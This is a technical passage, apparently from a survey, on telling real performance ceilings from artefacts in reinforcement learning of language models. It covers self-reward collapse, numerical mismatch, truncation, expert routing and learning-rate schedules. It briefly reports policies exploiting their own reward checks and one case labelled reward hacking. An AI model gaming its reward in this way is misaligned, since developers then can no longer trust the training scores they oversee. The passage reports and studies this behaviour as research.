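where ⟨F⟩ is the average over all problems. The term with 1/N is each problem's own sharpening, which slows down as N grows because training visits each problem less often. The shared term does not slow down, because every problem contributes to it.

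If two problems have logits of +0.5 and −0.5, their drifts cancel and v does not move. If a random fluctuation then raises both logits by 0.1, the drifts become +0.067 and −0.047, and their average of +0.010 moves v further in the same direction. At +2 and −2, the same shift gives an average of −0.004, which moves v back. Shared shifts grow only while the policy gives its favoured answer less than about 79% of the time.

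The outcome depends on whether the problems become confident before a shared shift grows large enough to reverse their answers. More problems mean slower sharpening and more time for the shift to grow. If every logit starts at distance a from zero, the critical number of problems is roughly

N_c ≈ 2.64 / (λ²G), with G = ln[0.0962 / F(a)].

The constant 2.64 comes from simulations. With λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the formula gives a transition at 514 problems, and in simulations it occurred at 536. Well above that number, all problems ended with the same answer, the reward approached 1, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level for two answers. Models that started above 79% confidence never collapsed in the simulations.

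The critical number is close to where He and colleagues saw the change, but this is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose λ rather than measuring it in a pretrained language model. The theory does fit one feature of the small runs. Over 600 updates of 32 problems each, training uses each problem about 600 times if the set has 32 problems, but only about once if it has 16,384. On the small set, the votes soon become unanimous, which leaves no signal to change the policy.

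Ding also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. The network trained briefly on correct answers, then on majority agreement alone. When the network had an ordinary output, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, and all six collapsed with 512 or more. Another version subtracted the network's output for the swapped halves from its output for the original input. This cancels any push that affects all inputs equally, and none of 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

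The intervention supports the role of a shared direction, but the network's design partly guarantees the result of zero collapsed runs. Swapping the halves of an input always reverses this network's answer, so it cannot give the same answer to every possible input, and Ding counts a run as collapsed only if at least three quarters of its training answers agree. In the ordinary network, a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common prevented this kind of collapse in all 24 runs where it was strong enough, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had learned an arbitrary rule that used both answers equally often, because it had other shared directions that the bonus did not control.

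The theory was also poor at predicting whether a particular network would collapse. Predictions from the network's state before RL were correct in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. One network that should have been safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The predictions fail partly because the strength of the sharing changes during training.

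Coupling between problems better explains why collapse depends on N, but so far the direct evidence comes from toy models and one small network. Coupling also weakens the claim that collapse is inevitable, since the number of problems and the model's starting confidence can decide whether it happens. Rewards based on agreement or confidence have a narrower limit that does look fundamental. They contain no information about which favoured answers are wrong, and no choice of batch size or penalty can supply it.

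### Why a sound verifier changes the outcome

Under self-reward, mode collapse and proxy failure are the same process. The policy gets more reward by producing less varied answers, so narrowing, a side effect of training with a verifier, becomes the objective. The reward and the true score diverge as they do under the over-optimisation law, but here the reward depends on the policy itself, so once the policy favours a wrong answer, the next update rewards that answer.

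A sound verifier breaks this loop whenever the group contains a right answer. If seven of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer and one is right, the right one gets an advantage of +2.65 with the verifier's reward and −2.65 with a majority-agreement reward. If all eight give the same wrong answer, neither reward changes the policy.

The verifier can also counteract a shared shift. If both favoured answers are right in the two-problem example with logits of +0.6 and −0.4, rewarding correctness gives drifts of +0.229 and −0.240. These average −0.006, so v moves back, whereas majority agreement moved it further away. The problem that the shift has made less certain pulls harder towards its right answer when correctness is rewarded, but less hard under majority agreement.

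An independent check may help even if the same model performs it. When He and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, they had the policy check its own solutions. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the check, then recovered, while the true score kept rising. Checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the solution, so the reward contained information that a vote among solutions lacks. The test covered only one simple puzzle, and the smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts.

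The collapse seen when a model is rewarded for its own confidence is weak evidence that more RL compute will lower scores when a verifier grades answers correctly. With such a verifier, a model that starts getting a training problem wrong loses reward, so a lasting fall in scores on the training problems would have to come from some other fault in the updates.

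## Training instabilities that look like a ceiling or a decline

Even with a sound verifier, a run can fail because the software turns correct rewards into bad updates. The score may crash, decline slowly or level off smoothly at too low a value.

### Answers cut off at the length limit

Answers usually get longer during RL, and a rollout that reaches the length limit stops before it gives a final answer. The truncation rate is the share of rollouts that end this way. If the software leaves truncated rollouts out of the update, the usable batch shrinks and the gradient becomes noisier.

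Khatri and colleagues found that truncation rates of 10–15% usually destabilised training at a batch size of 768. Scores then fell and did not recover unless someone intervened.

| Run | Truncation rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from which they developed ScaleRL | above 10% | broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours |
| GRPO recipe | rising | broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours |
| ScaleRL, batch size 768 | below 5% for over 90% of training | stable |
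| ScaleRL, batch size 2,048 | up to about 7% | stable to 100,000 GPU-hours |
| ScaleRL, answers up to about 32,000 tokens | about 4% at its peak, then below 2% | stable |
| ScaleRL, larger model (Scout) | below 2% | stable |

This is a correlation, and the smaller batch alone can't explain it. If the limit cuts off 12% of 768 rollouts, 676 remain. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so the gradient is only about 7% noisier. By the same calculation, the ScaleRL run with a batch size of 512 had a gradient about 22% noisier than the standard run's, yet it was stable and had almost the same fitted ceiling.

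A more likely problem is that truncation selectively removes long rollouts. Suppose 16 rollouts on a hard problem include four long answers that would have been right and 12 short ones that are wrong. If the limit cuts off the four long answers, only wrong answers remain and the problem gives no training signal. If the software ignores truncated answers, the policy also gets no penalty for exceeding the limit. Training then relies increasingly on problems with short solutions, and the score levels off or falls. Khatri and colleagues did not test this explanation. Long answers can also be a symptom, because a policy that is already deteriorating may produce rambling answers that reach the limit.

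Developers can control length by interrupting the model or by changing the reward. ScaleRL interrupts long reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens by inserting a sentence that tells the model to stop thinking and answer. The alternative, a length penalty, adds the following amount to the reward of a correct answer with |y| tokens:

clip((L_max − |y|) / L_cache − 1, −1, 0),

where the clip keeps the result between −1 and 0. Khatri and colleagues set L_max to 14,000 and L_cache to 2,000. A correct answer of 12,000 tokens loses nothing, one of 13,000 loses 0.5 and one of 14,000 loses 1. Using this penalty instead of interruptions did not improve the finished recipe.

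### Two programs that compute different probabilities

Most RL systems use one program to generate rollouts and another to compute updates, because each is fast at its own task. Both load the same parameters, so they should give every token the same probability. The probabilities differ slightly because the two programs add and multiply numbers in different orders, which changes how the results are rounded.

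The usual number format, BF16, has 16 bits but uses only 7 of them for the digits after the leading one, so the next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. Rounding to this format can make a sum depend on the order of addition. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice and rounds after each step, each sum rounds back to 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. The older FP16 format uses 10 bits for these digits, so the next number after 1 is about 1.00098, and both orders give 1.0059. But FP16 has a much smaller range, with a largest value of about 66,000, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for BF16.

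The difference in probabilities is usually tiny, but not for every token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two programs on the same model and found a few tokens that were nearly three times as likely under one program as under the other. In one example, the generating program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program gave a higher probability to a colon and a new line.

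For a whole answer, the probability ratio is the product of the ratios at every token:

π_train(y) / π_gen(y) = Π π_train(y_t) / π_gen(y_t).

Errors therefore compound with length. The table shows what happens when the training program's probabilities are always 0.1% too low and when they are randomly about 1% too high or too low.

| Tokens in the answer | Ratio if every token is 0.1% too low | Typical factor if errors of 1% are random |
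|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| 8,000 | 0.0003 | 2.4 |
| 32,000 | about 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.0 |

If the generating program gives an answer twice the probability that the training program does, that answer turns up twice as often as it would if the training program had done the sampling. Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying the answer's contribution by the training program's probability divided by the generating program's, here 0.5. With long answers, some of these ratios become so large that a few answers dominate the batch, so developers limit them. Truncated importance sampling replaces any ratio above a threshold C with C, while masked importance sampling drops the token or answer whose ratio exceeds C. With C = 2, a ratio of 5 counts as 2 under truncation and as 0 under masking.

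Ordinary clipping doesn't correct the mismatch between the generating program and the training program. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ratios. Suppose the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.08, the training program gives it 0.10 with the same parameters, and an update raises that to 0.11. The update ratio is 0.11/0.10 = 1.1, and the mismatch ratio is 0.10/0.08 = 1.25. Clipping the update ratio at 1.2 doesn't change the mismatch ratio. If the software instead clips the product of the two, 0.11/0.08 = 1.375, the token exceeds the limit even though the update raised its probability by only 10%.

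### What happens when the mismatch is removed

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested whether a more precise number format would be enough to fix the mismatch. Before training, they compared the probabilities that the training and inference programs gave to the same long answers. The mismatch grew with length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

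Qi and colleagues then built a training set without impossible problems, so that such problems could not cause a plateau. They sampled 40 answers to each MATH problem from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and kept the 1,460 problems that the model solved 20% to 80% of the time. A reliable method should approach 100% accuracy on these problems, and they required at least about 95%. They repeated the main comparison in two software frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

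| Format and method | Highest training accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | declined after the peak |
| BF16, GRPO with a truncated ratio for each token | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | collapsed later |
| BF16, GRPO with a masked ratio for each answer | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | stable |

The run in the third row was stable, but its lower scores were still an artefact. Its best accuracy was four points below the FP16 run's, and its best score on AIME 2024 was 34%, compared with 39%. Under FP16, the methods performed almost identically.

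Before RL, the model scored about the same in BF16, FP16 and the much more precise 32-bit format, FP32, so FP16 did not help by making the starting model better at mathematics. Training in BF16 became stable when the rollouts used FP32, but generating them took nearly three times as long. FP16 also gave better results with a 14-billion-parameter model and with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, which activates only part of its network for each token. Qi and colleagues do not claim that FP16 is always best, because its small range could cause overflow in extremely large models.

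*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduced VeXact, a system that removes the mismatch altogether. VeXact generates and trains with the same calculations in the same order, so the probabilities agree to the last bit. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics in separate runs with VeXact and with vLLM, a standard generation program. The vLLM run improved until step 280, then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the AIME score to 0.534. The mismatch was the only intended difference between the runs, so this is the strongest evidence that it can cause a decline by itself.

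The damage can look like a plateau or a gradual decline instead of a crash. With GRPO on a smaller model, the training reward stayed at about 0.93 under VeXact. In a vLLM run that took the old probabilities directly from the generating program, it sank to about 0.4 and stayed there without comparably large spikes in the loss. When the training program recomputed those probabilities instead, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after about step 1,665. The paper's explanation is that the optimiser improves the model as the training program computes it, and some of those improvements disappear when the generating program runs the model. In the first ten steps of another test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved the wrong way (down for tokens in good answers or up for tokens in bad ones), compared with none under VeXact.

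### How a fault can produce a smooth ceiling

The precision test by Khatri and colleagues gives the clearest example of a false ceiling. A model's final layer produces its logits. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a logit in that range can change it by up to 0.0625 and the odds of that token by about 6%. Developers at MiniMax had found the mismatch especially large in this layer, so Khatri and colleagues computed it in FP32 in both programs.

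This one change raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 with the same model, problems and reward. The increase is far larger than the 0.02 margin of error. A developer who had only the first run could have fitted a sigmoid that levelled off at 0.52 and concluded that more compute was pointless.

The size of the effect is less certain than that comparison suggests. The early tests were short, so each curve was fitted to only about 15 evaluations. The 0.02 margin comes from runs about four times as long, so it probably understates the error here. The FP32 layer raised the apparent ceiling and postponed the breakdown, but that recipe still became unstable at about 6,000 GPU-hours.

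Removing the fix from the finished ScaleRL recipe hardly changed the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model. A plausible reason is that the recipe's CISPO loss caps the probability ratio, which limits the damage from large mismatches. Khatri and colleagues report that the fix helped most with the GRPO and DAPO losses, which fits this explanation. The fix still improved the larger Scout model's results within the full recipe.

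An inequality from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, helps to explain why a fault might produce a plateau instead of a crash. Let η be the learning rate, G the squared length of the true gradient, V the variance of the noise in its estimate and L a constant for how sharply the gradient can change. If the noise has no bias, the expected improvement from one update is at least

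η(1 − Lη/2)G − (Lη²/2)V.

The first term is progress and the second is the reduction caused by noise. With L = 1, V = 1 and η = 0.1, they cancel when G is about 0.05. As the policy gets better at the problems, G shrinks towards this level and the inequality no longer guarantees progress. If V grows later, perhaps because answers have lengthened, the second term can exceed the first and the score may fall. Lowering η to 0.01 moves the break-even point to about 0.005, so the policy can get closer to its real limit, though each step makes less progress. The inequality gives only a minimum, so the score can keep improving even when G is below the break-even point. Averaging over more rollouts reduces noise but does not remove bias, so a biased gradient is worse in that respect.

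### Expert routing and its replay

Mixture-of-experts models are more vulnerable to small numerical differences. Some of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. When two scores are close, a small numerical difference can make the router switch to another expert, whereas in an ordinary layer it would change the output only slightly.

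Suppose the generating program scores experts 2, 7 and 5 at 2.000, 1.500 and 1.499 and uses the top two, 2 and 7. If rounding in the training program raises expert 5's score to 1.501, that program uses 2 and 5 instead. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training large models, notes that such switches can occur independently at every layer and for every token. If each of 50 layers has a 0.1% chance of switching per token, about 4.9% of tokens, or about 390 in an 8,000-token answer, go through at least one different expert.

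Routing replay removes these switches. The generating program records which experts it used, and the training program uses the same ones. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a version called Rollout Routing Replay. In this version, the training program still computes the experts' weights, by applying softmax to its own scores for the recorded experts. In the example, experts 2 and 7 get weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Because the weights depend on the current scores, the update can still train the router.

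Miles stores the record as one 32-bit number per token, per layer and per chosen expert. With 50 layers and eight experts per token, the record for an 8,000-token answer takes up about 13 megabytes, and a batch of 768 such answers takes up nearly 10 gigabytes.

Replay can also distort learning. After an update changes the router, the current model may select experts that the old one did not use, which *PR2* (2026) calls router drift. *PR2* points out that replaying the old choice can keep gradients from reaching experts that the model would use after later updates. *Router Drift Control* (2026) analyses the resulting gradient bias for Rollout Routing Replay. If the routing for a token has changed from experts 2 and 7 to experts 2 and 5, replay trains expert 7 on that token instead of expert 5. There is no such bias when the choices have not changed, so replay is safest when the rollouts are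 recent.

### Stale rollouts and clipping

Rollouts become stale when the policy changes after generating them. Developers accept some staleness because waiting for fresh rollouts would leave many processors idle. Usually, the policy generates a large batch of rollouts, and the training program splits it into k parts, one for each update. With k = 8, the last part comes from a policy that is seven updates old.

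ScaleRL uses another method, PipelineRL, which sends new parameters to the generating program after every update, even in the middle of an answer. One answer can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy. The training program pauses if it gets more than a set number of steps ahead of the generating program. Khatri and colleagues found that limits of four and eight steps worked equally well and chose eight.

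PipelineRL reached its ceiling with less compute than the usual method. Khatri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it also raised the ceiling. They describe the two ceilings as similar in their main comparison, but in an appendix they list PipelineRL among the few choices that change the ceiling. When they put the usual method back into the finished recipe with k = 8, the ceiling changed by no more than the margin of error. In a stable recipe, moderate staleness therefore seems mainly to increase the compute needed to reach the ceiling.

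Unlike numerical mismatch, staleness grows with the size and number of updates. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these two causes and their corrections. Some methods weight stale rollouts by their probability ratios. Another, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when a few heavily weighted rollouts dominate the batch, to avoid a large policy update based on little evidence.

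Clipping also limits the effect of stale rollouts, but a poorly chosen limit can itself lower the fitted ceiling. In Khatri and colleagues' tests of DAPO, raising the upper limit first increased the ceiling and then lowered it. A tight limit probably blocks useful changes to the probabilities of rare tokens, while a loose one allows larger, less reliable updates. CISPO was much less sensitive to the choice of limit, with caps of 4, 5 and 8 on the importance-sampling ratio giving nearly the same results.

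GSPO uses one probability ratio for a whole answer instead of one for each token. It performed nearly as well as CISPO, and small changes to its clipping limit had little effect once Khatri and colleagues had found the right order of magnitude. But several GSPO runs suddenly diverged in the middle of training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, restarting from an earlier checkpoint fixed the problem. On Scout, the instability came back after repeated restarts. Khatri and colleagues looked for a programming error but found none, so the cause remains unknown.

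Qi and colleagues also tested GSPO. In BF16, it was stable for longer than GRPO with a truncated ratio for each token. In VeRL, however, its gradient norm became NaN (not a number) after 1,200 steps, which stopped all further updates. On a chart, the score of a run that fails this way could look like a plateau.

### Is precision the root cause?

Qi and colleagues call numerical precision the root cause of the mismatch, but Zhang and colleagues disagree. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, using each batch of rollouts for only one update, which rules out staleness as a cause. Accuracy collapsed at around step 300, just as the mismatch rose. Switching to FP16 did not prevent a similar collapse. Of the importance-sampling corrections they tried, only truncating the ratio for each token prevented the collapse.

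Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch depends on how the model changes during training. When they reduced the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed low, although the number format was the same. The lower rate could simply have delayed the same collapse tenfold, to around step 3,000. They reply that the slower run did not just repeat the first at a tenth of the speed, because it improved in a sudden jump at around step 1,500.

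Their remedy uses answer length as a warning of collapse. In both models they tested, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100, well before the collapse. They also prove that, if the error per token has a fixed limit, the error in the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length allows up to nine times the error.

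Zhang and colleagues halve the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. On the 4-billion-parameter model, answers lengthened sharply near step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept training stable, while an interval of 250 only delayed the collapse. On the 8-billion-parameter model, answers lengthened sharply near step 90, and an interval of 160 worked best. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which answers lengthen. This rule fits both models, but two cases are too few to establish the multiplier. The schedule also stabilised training in FP16.

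These results are consistent with the VeXact experiments. Rounding can introduce the initial error, and large updates can move the model to a region where small errors have larger effects. In that case, either removing the error or taking smaller steps would help. The conflicting findings on FP16 are harder to reconcile because the two teams used different models, problems and training settings. FP16 clearly helps in many runs, but the evidence doesn't show that it fully solves the problem.

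The numerical problem also depends on where programs round, not only on the number format. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) points out that two programs can both store their results in BF16 but round at different points in the calculation. If one step produces 1.003 and the next subtracts 1, a program that rounds between the steps gets 0, while one that rounds only after the subtraction gets 0.003. Rounding at the same points could therefore bring two programs' results closer together without a more precise format.

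### Low-precision training that stays stable

*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generated rollouts in FP8 and trained in BF16, using each rollout for only one update. In the FP8 format it used, the next number above 1 is 1.125. If low precision always caused collapse, rollouts in an 8-bit format should be even worse.

On Qwen3-8B-Base, FP8 rollouts corrected with a truncated probability ratio for each token gave almost the same scores throughout training as BF16 rollouts. Without the correction, accuracy was noticeably lower. The mismatch was larger in FP8 than in BF16, but it stayed steady with the correction. A run can therefore get good results despite a fairly large mismatch if the mismatch does not grow and the update accounts for it. The BF16 run was stable without any correction, so this experiment does not show whether the correction could prevent a collapse.

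The mismatch did grow in a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with both FP8 and BF16. Qiu and colleagues attribute the growth to differences in expert selection that accumulate as the policy changes. The truncated ratio still kept the FP8 and BF16 scores close. Keeping the router in BF16 while the other main layers used FP8 reduced the mismatch, and raising the router to FP32 reduced it only a little further. FP8 made generation 10–20% faster on the first model and 30–50% faster on the second, which gives developers a strong reason to use it even though it needs a correction.

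Correcting the update does not remove the difference between the two programs, so the model is still optimised for one and run on the other. Qi and colleagues estimate that recomputing probabilities for the usual GRPO corrections also adds about 25% to the compute needed for training. In the VeXact experiments, training came close to the run without mismatch when it both truncated the ratio for each token and rejected whole answers with too much accumulated mismatch. But the thresholds matter, and a developer without an exact run for comparison has to find them by trial and error.

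## Tests that separate a ceiling from an artefact

A developer whose run has stalled rarely has a flawless verifier or a mismatch-free copy of the software for comparison, but easier tests can still help. The developer can keep training, look at what else changed when the score levelled off or fell, and check whether the score really changed.

### Continuing or restarting the run

If a score has reached a true ceiling, neither more training nor correcting the training settings will raise it. If the run stopped too early, the score will rise again when training continues under the same settings. If a faulty setting is holding the score back, more training under that setting won't raise it, but correcting the setting will.

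Continuing an unchanged run can therefore show that it had room to improve, but a flat result could mean either a ceiling or a fault. Khatri and colleagues write in their ScaleRL slides, "Cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer!" Their run that levelled off at 0.52 because of rounding in its final layer would probably have stayed near that level however long it ran. The two-branch restart suggested earlier for verifiers avoids this problem and works for any other setting too.

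One test is simply to keep training. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 trained its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model for 750 RL steps, released it, and then continued the run to 2,300 steps to produce Olmo 3.1. Ai2 stopped for lack of compute, and the paper reports that performance "had not yet fully saturated". Step 750 was therefore not the ceiling, but the claim that step 2,300 wasn't either is weaker because the paper doesn't support it with a fitted curve. The run may have kept improving because the recipe, like DAPO, replaces zero-variance problems until the batch is full, so late updates use as many informative rollouts as early ones.

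### A plateau made by the learning rate

Many training schedules lower the learning rate along a cosine curve. If the rate starts at η₀ and ends at zero, then after a fraction x of the run it is

η = η₀ (1 + cos πx) / 2.

Halfway through the run, the learning rate is half its starting value, and at 90% of the run it is 2.4% of that value. The last tenth of the run contributes less than 0.2% of the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so the policy hardly changes there. The score therefore flattens at whatever level it has reached, even if the model could learn much more from the same problems.

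Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, attribute a plateau in their training to this schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, then resumed from the plateau for 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Accuracy rose from 0.300 to 0.408. This measure counts correct answers in any format, whereas the reward also required the model to mark its final answer in a set way.

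| Stage | Right and in the required format | Right in any format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| End of the short run | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |
| After the restart | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.983 |

The starting figure of 0.300 is ambiguous, because the text gives it as the plateau's score but the table labels it as the base model's. The restart raised accuracy by 0.100 from its level at the end of the short run. The confidence intervals fit a test of about 120 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 for the difference between two scores. The gain is therefore less than two standard errors. A question-by-question comparison could be more precise, but Du and colleagues do not report one.

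The share of rewarded answers rose from 0.175 to 0.408, a gain of about four standard errors, so the run was not at the ceiling of its own reward. Much of that gain came from formatting. If accuracy had stayed at 0.308, near-universal use of the format would still have raised the share of rewarded answers to about 0.30.

Du and colleagues do not describe a second branch that continued at the decayed learning rate. Such a branch would probably have stayed flat, since the policy could barely move at that rate. Without it, though, the learning-rate schedule is a likely but unproven cause.

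A successful restart also does not mean that the model learned to solve problems that were out of its reach. With a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Du and colleagues collected 29 school problems that the base model got wrong with its most likely answer and the RL-trained model got right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5% per sample, so training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. With only 29 problems tested, up to about 10% of such problems could still be out of the base model's reach (at 95% confidence), and the sample contains only problems that RL had fixed. Still, the result shows that a plateau in single-attempt accuracy can be an artefact even when training adds nothing to coverage.

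### ProRL and BroRL

ProRL, NVIDIA's May 2025 recipe for prolonged training, uses a KL penalty to pull the policy towards a fixed reference model. It periodically resets the reference to the current policy, which drops the penalty to zero.

A reset can remove a plateau that the penalty caused. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the penalty limited the success rate on a very hard problem to 18%. A reset lets the odds of a right answer grow by another factor of 22,026, from 0.22 to about 4,850, and the success rate can exceed 99.9%.

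Even with resets, a ProRL model with 1.5 billion parameters levelled off after about 3,000 steps, so the penalty was probably not holding it back at that point. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested two branches from this checkpoint, one with ProRL's 16 rollouts per problem and the other with 512. Both branches raised the length limit from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens and ran on 64 GPUs.

| Rollouts per problem | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
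|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 134 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 512 rollouts, all three scores kept rising, and after 123 hours they were ahead of the 16-rollout branch at 134 hours. Liu and colleagues conclude that the plateau was an artefact of too little exploration. They explain it with a simplified model of a single update, in which answers that the group happens to miss can gain or lose probability for no good reason. An answer with probability p contributes

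p²(1 − p)^N

to this effect on average, where N is the number of rollouts. The largest possible contribution is about 0.0019 with 16 rollouts and 0.000002 with 512, roughly 900 times smaller. A second advantage is easier to observe. Only 41% of the samples came from groups with mixed rewards in the 16-rollout branch, against 62% in the other.

The evidence for an artefact is good, but the effect is small and its cause is less certain than the paper suggests. The 512-rollout branch also used a quarter as many problems per step, eight times as many rollouts in total, and a learning rate about 2.8 times as high, and any of these could explain the gain. The branch scored 0.33 points higher on more than 10,000 questions, and a statistical test put the odds against chance at more than a million to one. But the test accounts only for chance in the choice of questions. Each branch was trained only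 once, and the fitted ceilings of repeated ScaleRL runs differed by more than 0.33 points through chance alone.

The 16-rollout branch, which Liu and colleagues also describe as degrading, is better described as nearly flat. Its mathematics score fell from 62.08 to 62.02, a drop far too small to mean anything, and its code score was still rising. Its Reasoning Gym score fell more, by 0.65 points, mostly because of one category of puzzles.

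### Restarting a policy that has collapsed

A restart can also show whether damage is permanent. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) takes policies trained on rewards computed from their own confidence and switches them to GRPO with a real verifier for 40 steps. For one such reward, accuracy peaked at 0.146 after a restart from step 50. By step 105, entropy had dropped from about 0.8 to 0.13 and the reasoning had shrunk to about four tokens. A restart from there still reached 0.142, so low entropy had not destroyed the policy's ability to learn.

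With a different confidence reward, entropy had fallen further, to 0.08. The restart from step 105 reached 0.139 and then fell to 0.129, while the one from step 50 peaked at 0.143. The paper takes this as evidence that GRPO cannot rescue a policy once collapse is extreme enough. Two pairs of short runs, with differences of about a point, can't establish whether that limit exists or where it lies.

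### What else changes when the score turns

When a run approaches its ceiling, we expect the training reward and the independent score to flatten together while other measurements change slowly. The 100,000 GPU-hour ScaleRL run fit this pattern, as its scores flattened smoothly and there was little truncation. A fault usually produces another sign near the turning point, such as a jump in answer length or a training reward that rises while the independent score falls.

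In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) describe a run with both a plateau and a collapse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write hints for a 32-billion-parameter model, whose parameters stayed fixed. For each problem, the small model wrote eight lists of up to ten hints, and the large model made 128 attempts per list, divided among the hints. They tried two rewards. One was the success rate of the best hint on the list, and the other was 1 if any of the 128 attempts succeeded and 0 otherwise.

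They tested the hints on 1,000 held-out problems that the large model had failed 128 times without help. At step 200, pass@128 was 0.386 with the success-rate reward and 0.353 with the all-or-nothing reward. The all-or-nothing run caught up by about step 300, and both runs then stayed at around 0.38 to 0.40. Around step 750, the success-rate run fell to about 0.28 and only partly recovered.

Entropy rose sharply, and at the same time the KL divergence from the starting model grew and the truncation rate climbed to about 60% near step 720. Labiad and colleagues call this a training instability rather than overfitting, and the other explanations fit less well. Mode collapse would have lowered entropy. The same model graded both the training and the held-out answers, so exploiting its grading errors should have raised pass@128. Memorising the training problems would not by itself make the hints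 run past the length limit.

Truncation was also large enough to account for the fall. Without hints, pass@128 on these problems was 0.19. If 60% of the hint lists had become useless and the rest still gave 0.39, the average would be 0.27, close to the observed low point. The two figures come from slightly different steps, so the match may be partly luck. Truncation is at best the immediate cause, because something made the hints grow so long, and the signals do not show what. One way to find out would be to restart from before step 700 with a lower learning rate.

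The run with the all-or-nothing reward did not collapse, but it ended at step 750, just when the other run failed, so it is weak evidence that this reward is safer.

The runs with two different rewards improved at different speeds but levelled off at the same point, which suggests a limit that both runs shared. This could be the fixed large model, the training problems, or the cap of ten hints. In a separate test with total attempts fixed at 128, pass@128 rose from 22.7% with one hint to 36.5% with eight and 39.8% with ten. The gains were shrinking but had not stopped, so a higher cap might have raised the plateau a little.

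Results on the training problems alone can also wrongly suggest that a model has collapsed. In one of the longer runs by Du and colleagues, answers to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, but the same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length to other problems. Du and colleagues call this reward hacking. Since the reward required the right number, it seems more likely that the policy had memorised the training answers.

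Conversely, a policy can change substantially while its score stays flat. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) measures the share of possible solution types that a policy finds for 150 problems, with 320 samples per problem. The share was 0.178 before RL, 0.538 at step 50 and 0.253 at step 275. A developer who compared only the first and last figures would conclude that training had broadened the policy, although it had been narrowing for most of the run. The policy solved 91 problems at step 50. At step 275 it solved 58 of those and no others.

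*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found similar turnover. By the second pass through the training data, the policy could solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but by the twentieth it could no longer solve some of them. Such losses are evidence against a limit in the model, because a model that has solved a problem must be able to represent a solution. They suggest that something in the later training is responsible, and using an earlier checkpoint may be the simplest remedy.

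### Sampling error

Before looking for a cause, a developer should check that the change is larger than the noise. For m questions with n sampled answers each, the standard error of the average score is

SE = (1/m) √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n),

where pᵢ is the chance of solving question i. An AIME test has 30 questions. If the policy solves each of them half the time, the standard error is 9.1 points with one answer per question and 1.6 points with 32. For the difference between two checkpoints, these become 12.9 and 2.3 points. The error is smaller when the policy solves some questions almost always and others almost never.

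Gains late in training are small, so a benchmark's size affects whether they can be detected. A true gain of one point is less than half a standard error on AIME, even with 32 answers per question. On the 1,000 validation problems in the ScaleRL runs, with 16 answers each, it is nearly two standard errors. A small benchmark can therefore look flat while the validation score is still visibly rising.

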